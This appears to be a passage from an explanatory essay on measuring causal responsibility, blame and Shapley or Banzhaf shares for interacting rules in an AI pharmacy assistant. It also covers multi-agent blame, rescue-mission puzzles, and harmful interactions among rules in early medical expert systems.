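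The degree of blame also changes if it is calculated from beliefs formed after the harm. Suppose a farmer's spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. Before the farmer sprays, there is a 10 per cent chance that spraying will cause a cold the neighbour would not otherwise have caught. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that spraying caused it is one third, which is the probability of necessity, (30 − 20) / 30. If a cold costs $300, the loss due to spraying is $30 when calculated beforehand and $100 when calculated afterwards. Auditors work after the event, so they could easily judge authors by information that only the accident revealed.

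### Who can be to blame

A rule has no beliefs, so only the people who wrote, approved or kept it can be to blame, and their degrees of blame can differ. Suppose the person who wrote C thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that a child would falsely claim to be a clinician and ask for a dose. That person's degree of blame would fall from 0.95 to 0.0095. Suppose an engineer who had no part in writing C later kept it after reading complaints about such claims, put the chance at 60 per cent, and knew that P was live. The engineer's degree of blame would be 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3.

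Separating responsibility from blame also helps with rules that were never reached. If the check reads C first, P has no responsibility for the overdose. But if P's author had never heard of C, they would have expected P to be decisive and would have a high degree of blame.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) assigns responsibility in systems where an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. If a person working alone would have avoided a mistake, the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism are responsible. If a person would have made the same mistake, the human reviewer is responsible when the AI flagged the case. When the AI did not flag it, the AI and the designer are responsible, even though flagging would have changed nothing. The paper justifies this by judging the AI against the standard it ought to meet. For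 an auditor, holding the designer responsible is more useful than holding the AI responsible, because the designer can explain the decision and change the mechanism.

### Blameworthiness and the cost of doing otherwise

The degree of blame does not depend on what alternatives the agent had, or how hard they would have been. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but most people would not blame him.

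Their degree of blameworthiness compares the action taken, a, with each alternative, a′:

1. Subtract the probability of harm under a′ from the probability of harm under a. If the result is negative, use 0.
2. Find how much more a′ would have cost than a. If it would have cost less, use 0.
3. Multiply the result of step 1 by (N − extra cost) / N, where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. A larger N gives cost less weight.
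4. Repeat for every alternative and take the highest result.

Suppose the team that shipped C should have expected a 10 per cent chance of a serious overdose within a year. Asking for a licence number would have cut the chance to 2 per cent at an extra cost of 20 units. Leaving C out would have cut it to 1 per cent at an extra cost of 80, because real clinicians would have lost access. With N at 100, the licence check gives 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064, and leaving C out gives 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018. The team's blameworthiness is the larger figure, 0.064, for not asking for a licence number. With N at 1,000, cost counts for less and the figures are 0.0784 and 0.0828, so the team is mainly to blame for shipping C at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

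They also leave open whose probabilities to use, though they would not judge a drunk driver by the driver's own sincere belief that the drive is safe. The definition covers one outcome at a time, so a better alternative counts only if it would have made that outcome less likely. It also leaves out intention, which they define separately.

Blameworthiness can differ sharply from the degree of blame. In the earlier example, the author expected the teenager's conversation and was 90 per cent sure that P was not live. Ignoring costs, leaving out C would have lowered the expected chance of harm from 1 to 0.1, so the author's blameworthiness is 0.9, close to the degree of blame, 0.95. If the author had been certain that P was live, leaving out C would not have lowered that chance, so blameworthiness would be 0, while the degree of blame would be 1/2.

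If the teams behind C and P each knew about the other's rule, neither would be blameworthy, although together they could have prevented the overdose. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe the same problem among 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each joins in and has a blameworthiness close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group's blame, taking into account how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate, and then split it among them. If all 100 overfish, each fisherman's degree of responsibility is small but not 0. It is 1/91, because 90 others would have to stop before his choice mattered.

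### Which changes count, and how many

The degree of responsibility counts every change equally, even when some are more realistic than others. P might be a setting that someone switched on by mistake an hour before the overdose, or a policy that had been in place for years. C's degree is 1/2 in both cases, though removing the mistaken setting is a much smaller departure from what happened. Chockler and Halpern mention the option of ruling out unreasonable contingencies, but this only allows a change to be counted fully or not at all. An auditor who reports a degree should also list the changes behind it, so that readers can judge how realistic they are.

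The result also depends on how finely the model divides the system. Suppose P is really three separate filters, any of which would have released the dose to the parent's account. All three would then have to be changed before C mattered, and C's degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. If P is instead one filter with three conditions that must all hold, breaking any one of them would disable it, and C's degree would stay at 1/2. Treating parts as separate only if engineers can change them separately leaves less room for manipulation, but teams could still divide their own code to suit themselves.

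Leaving something out of the model has a larger effect. Halpern points out that an unattended campfire cannot be the cause of a forest fire in a model that has no variable for it. In the pharmacy model, the parent's professional account is a background fact, so the decision to leave it logged in gets no responsibility, whatever the parent did.

### A rival measure

Braham and van Hees (2009) object in *Degrees of Causation* that Chockler and Halpern's number does not give an action's share in bringing about an outcome. Their measure starts from the NESS test. They argue that an action either is or isn't necessary to a given sufficient set, but that one action can be necessary to more of these sets than another. They count the sets to which each action is necessary and divide by the total for all actions, so the shares sum to 1.

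In the pharmacy there are three sufficient sets: {D, C}, {D, P} and {D, C, P}. D is necessary to all three, C only to {D, C}, and P only to {D, P}. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Braham and van Hees count the set {D, C, P} even though it is not minimal, and they defend this choice with the example of a five-member committee. A proposal passes if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote in favour. Counting only minimal sets would give member 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13, although member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. Counting every sufficient set gives member 1 a share of 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all five members 1/3, because each needs two other votes to change before their own vote is decisive. Braham and van Hees's measure does better in this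 example because it reflects member 1's greater power.

This measure also depends on how the causes are divided up. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin in a river, and any one toxin would kill the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. If firm 1 buys firm 3 and dumps both toxins, a count by firm gives 1/2 to each remaining firm, although the same toxins enter the river. Braham and van Hees solve this by counting each toxin as a separate action and adding up each firm's total, which gives 2/3 to firm 1 and 1/3 to firm 2. That works only if everyone agrees on what the separate actions are. If P is really three filters, C's share falls from 1/5 to 1/19, a steeper drop than under Chockler and Halpern's measure.

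Braham and van Hees warn against reading a causal share as a degree of responsibility. If a junior officer orders the unlawful execution of a prisoner and a senior officer who could have countermanded the order stays silent, their causal shares are equal, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible. Philosophers still debate whether causal contribution comes in degrees, a question Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) discuss in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*.

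### Failed team plans

Alechina and colleagues apply responsibility and blame to plans that several agents carry out together. In one example, agent 2 must finish a preparatory task, then agent 1 must lay cables for traffic signals, and then agent 2 must surface the road. Agent 2 does neither of its tasks, so the cables never go in, and nobody can tell whether agent 1 would have laid them.

An agent's responsibility is the fraction of the omissions in the joint cause that it controlled. If agent 1 was willing, the joint cause of the failure is agent 2's two omissions, so agent 1 has no responsibility. If agent 1 was unwilling, the joint cause contains three omissions, so agent 1's responsibility is 1/3 and agent 2's is 2/3. An observer who assumes that agents intend to do their tasks unless there is evidence to the contrary would assign agent 1 a degree of blame of 0. An observer who thought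 there was a 20 per cent chance that agent 1 was unwilling would assign it 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07.

The paper also proves how hard these numbers are to compute. For causal models in general, deciding whether a factor's degree of responsibility reaches a given level is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. For team plans it is NP-complete, because the equations contain "and" and "or" but never "not". If each task's preconditions can be satisfied in only one way, a computer can find the degrees in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows manageably with the size of the plan.

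The pharmacy's equation, D and (C or P), also has no "not", but it is not in the easiest class because it has two routes to release. This hardly matters with three rules. In a large system, checking whether a proposed group of rules is a joint cause is still easy as long as no rule both helps and hinders the harm. Finding the smallest such group that contains a given rule is the computationally hard part.

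### Using the numbers in an audit

An audit that relied on degrees of responsibility would report 1 for D and 1/2 for each release rule. The pharmacy would learn that removing C could prevent this overdose only if another rule were removed too, but it would need the list of preventing sets to see that the other rule is P. It would not learn how often either rule leads to harm, or what real clinicians would lose if both were removed.

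An audit of blame would report a separate figure for each person who wrote, approved or kept a rule. Each figure would depend on what that person knew and expected at the time, which the assistant's logs do not record. Without dated design notes and approvals, the auditor would have to rely on what people say after the overdose, when they have good reason to remember their expectations in a way that reduces their blame.

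## Dividing one harm into shares: the Shapley and Banzhaf values

### Adding the rules in every order

Dividing compensation for a loss or charging several teams for an incident requires shares that sum to the whole amount. Unlike degrees of responsibility, the Shapley value provides such shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide what people gain by cooperating, and others have since used it to divide costs, damages and blame.

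To calculate the Shapley value, an auditor starts with no rules in force, adds them one at a time, and records how much the harm changes when each rule is added. This change, called the rule's marginal contribution, depends on the order, so the auditor averages it over every possible order. The three pharmacy rules can be added in six orders.

| Order of adding | D's contribution | C's contribution | P's contribution |
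|---|---|---|---|
| D, C, P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D, P, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, D, P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, P, D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, D, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P, C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

C completes the harm only when it arrives after D and before P. D completes the harm whenever at least one release rule has already arrived.

For n rules, the Shapley value of rule i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

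The sum runs over every set S of the other rules, |S| is the number of rules in S, and n! is the number of possible orders. The fraction in the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the rules in S arrive before i. With three rules, this proportion is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one rule, and 1/3 for the set containing both other rules.

The Banzhaf value, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in the 1960s to study voting power, gives every set of the other rules the same weight:

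β(i) = [ 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ] × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Four sets of rules leave out D. Adding D causes the harm in three of them, so D's Banzhaf value is 3/4. Adding C causes the harm only when D alone is in force, so C's value is 1/4, and so is P's. In a case like this, a rule's Banzhaf value is the chance that adding it would cause the harm if someone tossed a fair coin to switch each of the other rules on or off.

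| Rule | Removing one rule at a time | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Banzhaf value, rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| P | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

The rescaled Banzhaf shares match those from Braham and van Hees's measure because both methods count the sets to which a rule is necessary. The Banzhaf and Shapley values differ by more than a normalizing constant, contrary to Sempere's description in *Shapley Values II* (2020), because no rescaling turns the Banzhaf ratio of 3 : 1 : 1 into the Shapley ratio of 4 : 1 : 1.

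Both values depend heavily on the baselines. Suppose again that, without D, the assistant would still give the dangerous dose half the time whenever a release rule let it through. C and P now each add 0.5 when they arrive first, and D adds only 0.5 when it arrives after either of them. The Shapley value of every rule is then 1/3, so D's share has fallen by half even though the teenager's conversation is the same.

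### Four conditions and what they mean for blame

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method of division that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the whole harm, or more exactly to v(all rules) − v(no rules).
- Symmetry: two rules that make the same difference to every set of other rules get equal shares.
- Null player: a rule that never changes the harm gets nothing.
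- Additivity: if an auditor adds two harms together and divides the total, each rule's share is the sum of its shares of the two harms.

The pharmacy example shows why only one division satisfies these conditions. Its harm function is the sum of a harm that needs D and C and a harm that needs D and P, minus a harm that needs all three, because the sum counts the teenager's case twice. Symmetry, efficiency and the null player condition require an equal split of each of these simple harms among the rules it needs. By additivity, D gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and C and P each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Every harm function can be broken down into simple harms in this way, so the conditions always determine the shares.

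The Banzhaf value meets every condition except efficiency. When a harm occurs only if ten rules are all present, each rule's value is 1/512, and the ten values add up to about 2 per cent of the harm. Rescaling the values restores efficiency but breaks additivity.

The uniqueness proof is only as persuasive as its premises, and one of them, efficiency, requires the whole harm to be divided into shares. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has its own portion of it. On that view, a group can be to blame for something without the blame being divisible among its members. This seems a fair description of two rules that are dangerous only in combination.

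Symmetry is plausible for causes but much less plausible for people. In one of Sempere's examples, an altruistic project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who provides all the money and does all the work. In another version, Pamela makes the call and then splits the money and the work with Anna. The project needs both people in each version, so Peter gets half the credit in the first and Pamela gets half in the second. Similarly, C and P have equal shares of the overdose even if one team tested its rule for months and the other shipped its rule overnight. Weighted versions of the Shapley value can account for such differences, but someone has to justify the weights.

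The null player condition correctly assigns the spelling rule no share of the harm. It also assigns no share to a team that wrote a rule to release every dose to everyone, if a typing error stopped the rule from working. That rule did not cause the overdose, but the team still deserves some blame for writing it.

Additivity lets an auditor divide harms case by case and then add up each rule's shares. In the year with 1,000 dangerous doses, D and C split equally the 700 that only C released, and D and P split equally the 200 that only P released. The remaining 100 divide as the teenager's dose did. The yearly totals are about 517 doses for D, 367 for C and 117 for P, which sum to 1,000 apart from rounding. The probabilities of necessity for the same year summed to 1.9.

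Additivity is a doubtful premise about blame because it ignores what people learn between harms. An overdose that follows a warning is morally worse than an identical one before the warning. An auditor can give the later case more weight, but that weight has to come from outside the method.

### Sharing the blame of a group

Friedenberg and Halpern assess the blame of a group whose members may each be blameless alone. For each option open to the group, they take how much less likely the harm would be if the members coordinated on it, and multiply that reduction by (N − extra cost) / N, as for an individual. The cost now includes the effort of coordinating. The group's blameworthiness is the highest result across these options. It never falls as the group grows, because a larger group can still do whatever a smaller group within it could.

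They then divide the whole group's blame among its members by the Shapley value, using group blameworthiness in place of the harm function. They justify this with a theorem that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985, which shows that the Shapley value is the only division that meets the conditions of efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if a person adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as in another, that person's own blame must be at least as great in the first scenario. Because the theorem does not assume additivity, anyone who rejects additivity but accepts these three conditions still arrives at the Shapley value.

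Suppose the teams were certain that a conversation like the teenager's would occur, and let N be 100. The team behind D could have withdrawn its instruction at a cost of 80, because real clinicians would have lost exact doses. Its blameworthiness as a group of one is therefore 0.2. The teams behind C and P could have tightened both release rules at a cost of 20, so their blameworthiness is 0.8 as a pair, though 0 for each alone. The blameworthiness of all three teams together is also 0.8. Averaging over the six orders gives about 0.13 to the team behind D and 0.33 to each of the others. D has the largest share of the causation, but its team has the smallest share of the blame because withdrawing D's instruction had a higher cost than tightening the release rules.

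Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate their method with a seven-member committee. A bill needs four votes to pass but fails because five members vote no. Member 1 believed that the others each had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that a group of members could raise everyone's chance by lobbying. Given those beliefs, the whole committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and member 1's share is 0.073. Member 2 believed the same but would have given up less by switching sides, and has a share of 0.120. Member 3 thought lobbying was less effective. That lowers the committee's blameworthiness to 0.317 but makes member 3's share 0.079, slightly higher than member 1's, because a single vote matters more when lobbying is less effective.

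Each of these shares comes from a different calculation, based on one member's beliefs and costs. Efficiency holds within each calculation, but if an auditor took each member's share from that member's own calculation, the shares need not add up to any particular total.

### What the members of a set are supposed to do

The harm function v(S) gives the harm when the rules in S are in force and the others are at their baselines. With people or AI agents, it is less obvious what to assume those outside S are doing, and researchers have made different choices.

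| Approach | Those in the set | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Baier and colleagues, forward | Choose a joint strategy to prevent the harm | May do anything |
| Baier and colleagues, causal backward | Could have acted differently | Keep to the strategies they actually had |
| Niu and colleagues | Switch to the safest action at one moment | Repeat what they did at that moment |
| Mu and Najib | Keep to what they actually did | Try to avoid the harm |

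In their game-theoretic account, Baier and colleagues give a group the value 1 if it could have prevented the harm and 0 if it could not, and calculate Shapley values from these. The pharmacy's shares are the same whether we use preventing sets or sufficient sets. If an auditor starts with all three rules in force and removes them one at a time, removing D ends the harm in four of the six orders.

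Forward responsibility requires a strategy that prevents the harm whatever everyone else does. Backward responsibility concerns one actual course of events and can be strategic or causal. A group has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point, it could have prevented the harm and knew enough to do so. Causal backward responsibility does not depend on what the group knew.

In one of their examples, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims. Each can help one victim, and only the first does. If the other three would never have helped, each has a causal backward responsibility of 1/3. If the fourth would have helped had the third set an example, the third's responsibility rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each. These shares match those in the pharmacy example because the third bystander, like D, could have changed the outcome alone, while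 the second and fourth would both have had to act.

Knowledge matters in another example, in which guard 1 loads a gun, guard 2 declines to fire it, and guard 3, who has seen everything, shoots a prisoner. Guard 3 has all the strategic backward responsibility because he had the last clear chance to prevent the death. But if guard 3 would not have fired had the gun been left unloaded by guard 1, guards 1 and 3 each have a causal backward responsibility of 1/2. Auditors of AI agents could face the same choice between strategic and causal responsibility when a final agent approves an action that an earlier one proposed.

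Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply the Shapley value to physical systems such as cars. For each moment before a crash, they suppose that the members of a set switch to the actions that make a crash least likely, while the others repeat what they did. They also suppose that everyone acts safely from the next moment on. They add up the resulting crash probabilities over all moments, calculate Shapley values and rescale them to sum to 1.

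Niu and colleagues tested the method on three crashes in a driving simulator, based on scenarios from the US road safety agency. A driver who hit a pedestrian got a share of 1, and a car alongside got 0. A driver who hit a truck while merging onto a highway also got 1. In the third crash, a car making a U-turn hit a motorcycle coming along the road, and each got 0.5 because either could have stopped. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out the law and the conventions of the road. Many people would want to know who had the right of way before accepting an equal split.

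Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with outcomes that depend partly on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If car 1 brakes, it has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop, and for car 2 the figure is 60 per cent. Neither brakes, and they crash. The value of a set is the lowest crash probability that everyone outside it could have achieved, given what its members did:

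- Both cars in the set: 1, since neither braked.
- Car 1 only: 0.6, because car 2 would have braked and might have failed to stop.
- Car 2 only: 0.2, for the corresponding reason.
- Neither car: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the chance that both would have braked and failed.

Car 1's Shapley value is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and car 2's is 0.24. Car 1 has more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares sum to 0.88 rather than 1 because a 12 per cent risk would have remained whatever the cars did. It is sensible to leave that unavoidable risk out of the blame, and an audit of a system with unavoidable failures could do the same.

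In this approach, responsibility is no longer additive across outcomes. A car can have some responsibility for crashing, or for passing safely, but none for "crashing or passing safely", which was bound to happen.

### Rules that never ran and systems nobody would deploy

If the output check reads C first and stops, P never fires. The harm function is unchanged, however, so P still gets 1/6, the same share as C. Equal shares may be appropriate when blaming people, as Baier and colleagues argue in their survey for Suzy and Billy, but they are a serious defect in an account of what the software did.

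An auditor can correct this by changing the harm function to hold fixed the logged fact that P did not fire. The harm then occurs only if D and C are both in force, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for D, 1/2 for C and 0 for P. The values can reflect pre-emption only if the auditor has already found it by other means.

Both values also average over sets of rules that nobody would deploy. C's entire share comes from the difference it makes when added to D alone. With only D in force, the assistant drafts exact doses and the check holds back every one, which no pharmacy would want. If an auditor excludes orders of adding the rules that pass through that state, the two that start with D drop out. D completes the harm in all four that remain, so its share is 1 and the release rules get 0, the same result as removing one rule at a time.

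A defender can reply that v(D) shows how the harm depends on the rules, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone would sell such a system. Engineers learn from test configurations that they would never ship. This reply is good where an auditor can measure v(D) in a test environment, but weaker where the strange configuration makes the model behave in ways that have no bearing on the real system. In either case, a choice that moves C's share from 1/6 to 0 belongs in the audit report.

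Redundant rules cause a related difficulty. If the pharmacy had ten release rules and the teenager satisfied all of them, each rule would have a share of 1/110 and D would have 10/11. Every careless release rule the pharmacy added would shift more of the harm onto D, the one instruction with a clear purpose.

Shares also change when an auditor groups the rules differently. Treating C and P as a single release policy raises their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2. Treating D as two instructions, both necessary for an exact dose, raises D's total from 2/3 to 5/6. Sempere discusses the same effect with two organizations that rescue puppies. One pulls them from the water, the other dries them, and each gets half the credit. If the second splits into a group that dries and a group that supplies towels, those two groups together get two thirds.

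The Banzhaf value is steadier in one respect, since a merged rule's value always equals the sum of the two original rules' values. C and P total 1/2 whether merged or not. But merging them still lowers D's value from 3/4 to 1/2.

### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the "share-of-the-total" view, which divides an outcome into shares when deciding what to do. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, illustrates the view with two friends who save 100 lives together and take credit for 50 each.

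In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, four people must stand on a platform to lift 100 trapped miners to safety. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Your share of the miners would be 25, which is more than ten, so on the share-of-the-total view you should stay. But if you stay, only 100 people survive instead of 110.

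The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the Shapley value might also fail on Parfit's cases, and Sempere worked through several of them in reply. He counted 100 lives for any group of four, ten for any smaller group that includes you, and either 110 or 100 for all five, depending on whether you leave. Your Shapley value is then 28 if you leave and 26 if you stay, so it favours leaving. The difference is only two because the ten extra lives are divided equally among all five people.

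Parfit's Second Rescue Mission is the reverse case. The 100 people will die unless all four potential rescuers join in, and you could instead save 50 others alone. Judged by equal shares, you should go elsewhere, because your share of the 100 is only 25, but joining saves twice as many people. Your Shapley value is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you don't, so choosing the higher value is again right.

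Unlike an equal split, the Shapley value accounts for what you could do alone and who could replace you, so it avoids Parfit's objection in these cases. But anyone who knows enough to calculate the shares of 28 and 26 already knows that 110 lives are more than 100, so the shares add nothing to the decision.

For harms that several acts overdetermine, Parfit argued instead that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, observes that this part of Parfit's case rests mainly on intuitions about overdetermination. In the pharmacy case, we would judge C and P wrong as a pair, without having to divide the overdose between them. Sempere, by contrast, assigns half a death to each of two people who simultaneously shoot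 a victim, and admits that the result is counterintuitive.

### Shapley values or counterfactuals

The disagreement is more active in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with limited money and therefore care about who deserves credit for it. They have often measured a person's impact by comparing the world with and without that person, which is a numerical version of the but-for test. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued for replacing this measure and started a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum.

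One of his examples concerns two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. A large project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Two small projects cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units apiece. If both donors support the large project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, compared with 10 for a small project. But funding the two small projects would produce 20 units in total instead of 15. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so donors who use it to choose would fund the small projects.

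He also imagined ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, where the first release does all the damage. The damage would have happened without any one of them, so the counterfactual measure assigns no harm to anyone. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the harm.

Ord objected that this reasoning fails once other people have committed themselves. If Bob has already paid for half of the large project, Alice can either complete it, producing 15 units, or fund a small one, producing ten. If she compares only her 7.5-unit share of the large project with the ten units from the small one, she will choose the small one, which is the worse choice. Ord proposed treating settled decisions as part of the background and dividing credit only among people whose choices are still open.

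Sempere replied that this would reward people for committing first, since a donor could pay early into a favourite project and leave others no sensible choice but to complete it. He traced the disagreement to decision theory, specifically to whether a person should consider only what their own act will now cause. He also grew more cautious about his original proposal. He distinguished dividing up credit after the event from coordinating, rewarding, punishing and creating incentives, and warned that Shapley values serve those social purposes imperfectly.

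The argument continues in *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), which considers two people whose independent actions together save two lives, neither of which would have saved anyone alone. It holds that each person should count two lives rather than one, and that Parfit settled the matter in 1984. Two is the right number for a person deciding whether to act, given that the other will act regardless, but using it to divide a reward afterwards means paying for four lives when only two were saved.

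Ord's proposal is directly useful in audits. Suppose another company controls P and will not change it. With P in the background, D's share of the overdose is 1 and C's is 0, so the pharmacy can correctly conclude that removing C alone will achieve nothing. If the pharmacy instead regards D as essential and puts it in the background, C and P get 1/2 each. The risk, which Sempere described, is that a team can drop out of the calculation by declaring its rule untouchable, leaving the others to share the harm.

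### The cost of the calculation

Calculating an exact Shapley or Banzhaf value for n rules requires knowing the harm under all 2ⁿ settings. If the assistant's answers vary from run to run, each setting also needs repeated trials. Ten rules with 200 trials per setting would take 204,800 runs. Niu and colleagues needed about 3 seconds for one of their two-car crashes and 88 seconds for the crash with three vehicles. Baier and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly check whether a given group is responsible, but they place calculating the shares in #P, a class of counting problems, many of which have no known fast solution.

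Because the exact calculation needs so many settings, auditors usually estimate the Shapley value by sampling. The auditor picks an order at random, adds the rules one at a time, records each marginal contribution and repeats. Each rule's average contribution approaches its Shapley value as the number of orders grows. With 20 rules, 1,000 random orders need at most about 19,000 settings, compared with more than a million for the exact calculation. The marginal contributions within each order sum to the whole harm, so the estimated shares do too.

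For a harm that either happens or doesn't, a sample of 1,000 orders would put D's estimated share within about 0.03 of 2/3 in 95 per cent of attempts. But a rule that completes the harm in only one of every 1,000 possible orders has a 37 per cent chance of never doing so in the sample, and the auditor would then report its share as 0. To estimate Banzhaf values, the auditor can instead toss a coin to decide whether to include each of the other rules, then compare the results with and without the rule in question.

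Niu and colleagues suggest a shortcut for large systems. They change one agent's action at a time and calculate shares only among the agents whose change would have made the crash noticeably less likely. This saves a lot of work, but it has the same weakness as the but-for test. In the pharmacy, the shortcut would discard C and P and assign the whole overdose to D.

### Shares in an audit report

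An audit based on the Shapley value would attribute two thirds of the overdose to D and a sixth to each release rule. A Banzhaf audit would report 3/4 for D and 1/4 for each release rule, and would need to warn readers that these figures are not percentages of the harm.

Neither set of numbers measures how much harm a repair would prevent. The Shapley value gives C and P a third of the harm between them, but removing both rules would have prevented all of it. Removing only one of them would have prevented none. An engineer who ranked repairs by share would start with D and might never consider tightening the two release rules together. If the check reads C first, P never fired, and the report would also omit this fact unless the auditor had built it into the harm function.

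## Rules that are sound alone and harmful together

A rule's Shapley value does not show whether the rule is defective. The pharmacy's engineers would want to know this before changing anything, because a defective rule and a clash between good rules need different repairs. Suppose the team meant rule C to release doses only to users with a valid licence number, but a bug made it accept anyone who claimed to be a nurse. An engineer could find this defect by comparing C with its specification, and fix it without touching the other rules. If D, C and P all work as intended, the overdose comes from an interaction, which is the difference between the rules' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects.

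An auditor cannot distinguish these situations using the harm function v alone, because the eight values in the pharmacy's table are the same whether C accepts unverified claims by mistake or by design. The auditor also needs a standard that each rule should meet, and a judgment that a rule is sound alone is only as reliable as that standard.

### Good rules and wrong diagnoses

In the 1980s, builders of medical expert systems found that rules could interact harmfully. Their programs weighed evidence with hundreds of if-then rules, each with a strength from −1 (strongest evidence against a disease) to 1 (strongest evidence for it). Wilkins and Ma (1989), in *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases*, call a set of rules "sociopathic" if every rule passes a quality test individually but some subset performs better than the full set, regardless of how much computing power is available. This last condition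 excludes programs that do worse only because extra rules slow them down.

Wilkins and Ma, who published a journal version of their work in 1994, hold that almost every set of uncertain rules is sociopathic. Heckerman and Horvitz had already argued in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1986) that developers can treat such rules as independent modules only under restrictions that practical applications rarely meet.

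One of Wilkins and Ma's rules, R1, adds evidence for an infection with the bacterium Klebsiella if the patient has had surgery and has a gram-negative infection, a broad class that includes Klebsiella. Of 104 training cases, 23 had Klebsiella, and R1 fires correctly on 10 of these and wrongly on 8 of the other 81. The rule's strength is (p − b) / (p × (1 − b)), where p is the proportion of Klebsiella among the cases where the rule fires (10/18) and b is the proportion among all cases (23/104). This gives a strength of 0.77.

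A rule of strength 0.77 should sometimes be wrong, so its eight errors do not show that it is defective. The other rules' contributions determine whether an error leads to a wrong diagnosis.

An engineer might still try to narrow the rule to R2, which requires neurosurgery instead of any surgery and fires wrongly on only two cases. But R2 also fires on only about a quarter of the patients who have Klebsiella, compared with 43 per cent for R1, and its strength rises to 0.92. Wilkins and Ma point out that this makes the two remaining errors harder for other rules to outweigh. An engineer could also add a rule that counts against Klebsiella in the eight cases, but that rule will be wrong about some other patients, who may then need a further rule to correct it.

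### Why fixing one case at a time can fail

Engineers of the period usually debugged a rule set by running cases until one went wrong, finding the rules that had supported the wrong answer, and editing or deleting one of them. Wilkins and Ma use six rules and ten cases to show that this method can get stuck, even if deletion is the only edit allowed. All six rules together misdiagnose cases 4 and 5.

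- An engineer who starts with case 4 finds that rules 4 and 5 supported the wrong answer. Deleting rule 4 would make case 6 go wrong, so the engineer deletes rule 5. After that, at least one case stays wrong whichever rule goes next.
- A procedure that looks at all the cases before each deletion removes rule 1 first, which corrects case 5. It can then remove rule 4, which corrects case 4 and leaves no errors.

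In case 6, rule 4 was needed only while rule 1 was present. An engineer could not discover this by inspecting rule 4.

Trying every selection of rules would avoid the trap, but Wilkins and Ma's main test used about 370 rules, which have roughly 10¹¹¹ selections. Wilkins and Ma prove that finding the best selection is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any method to be fast on every rule set. The proof starts from the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of logical clauses. Each variable becomes a rule, which stays in the set if the variable is true. Each clause becomes a case, which the program diagnoses correctly exactly when the clause is satisfied. A fast way to find the best selection would therefore also solve the classic problem quickly.

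Wilkins and Ma make this translation work with a specially designed formula for combining the evidence in each case. Their proof therefore covers the general problem but does not rule out a shortcut for a particular program.

One approximate search ranks the rules that contributed to wrong diagnoses, deletes the worst few, reruns every case, and undoes the last deletion if errors increase. In a test on 112 solved cases from the library of MYCIN, an early medical expert system developed at Stanford, deleting 21 of about 370 rules raised the number of correct diagnoses from 73 to 80.

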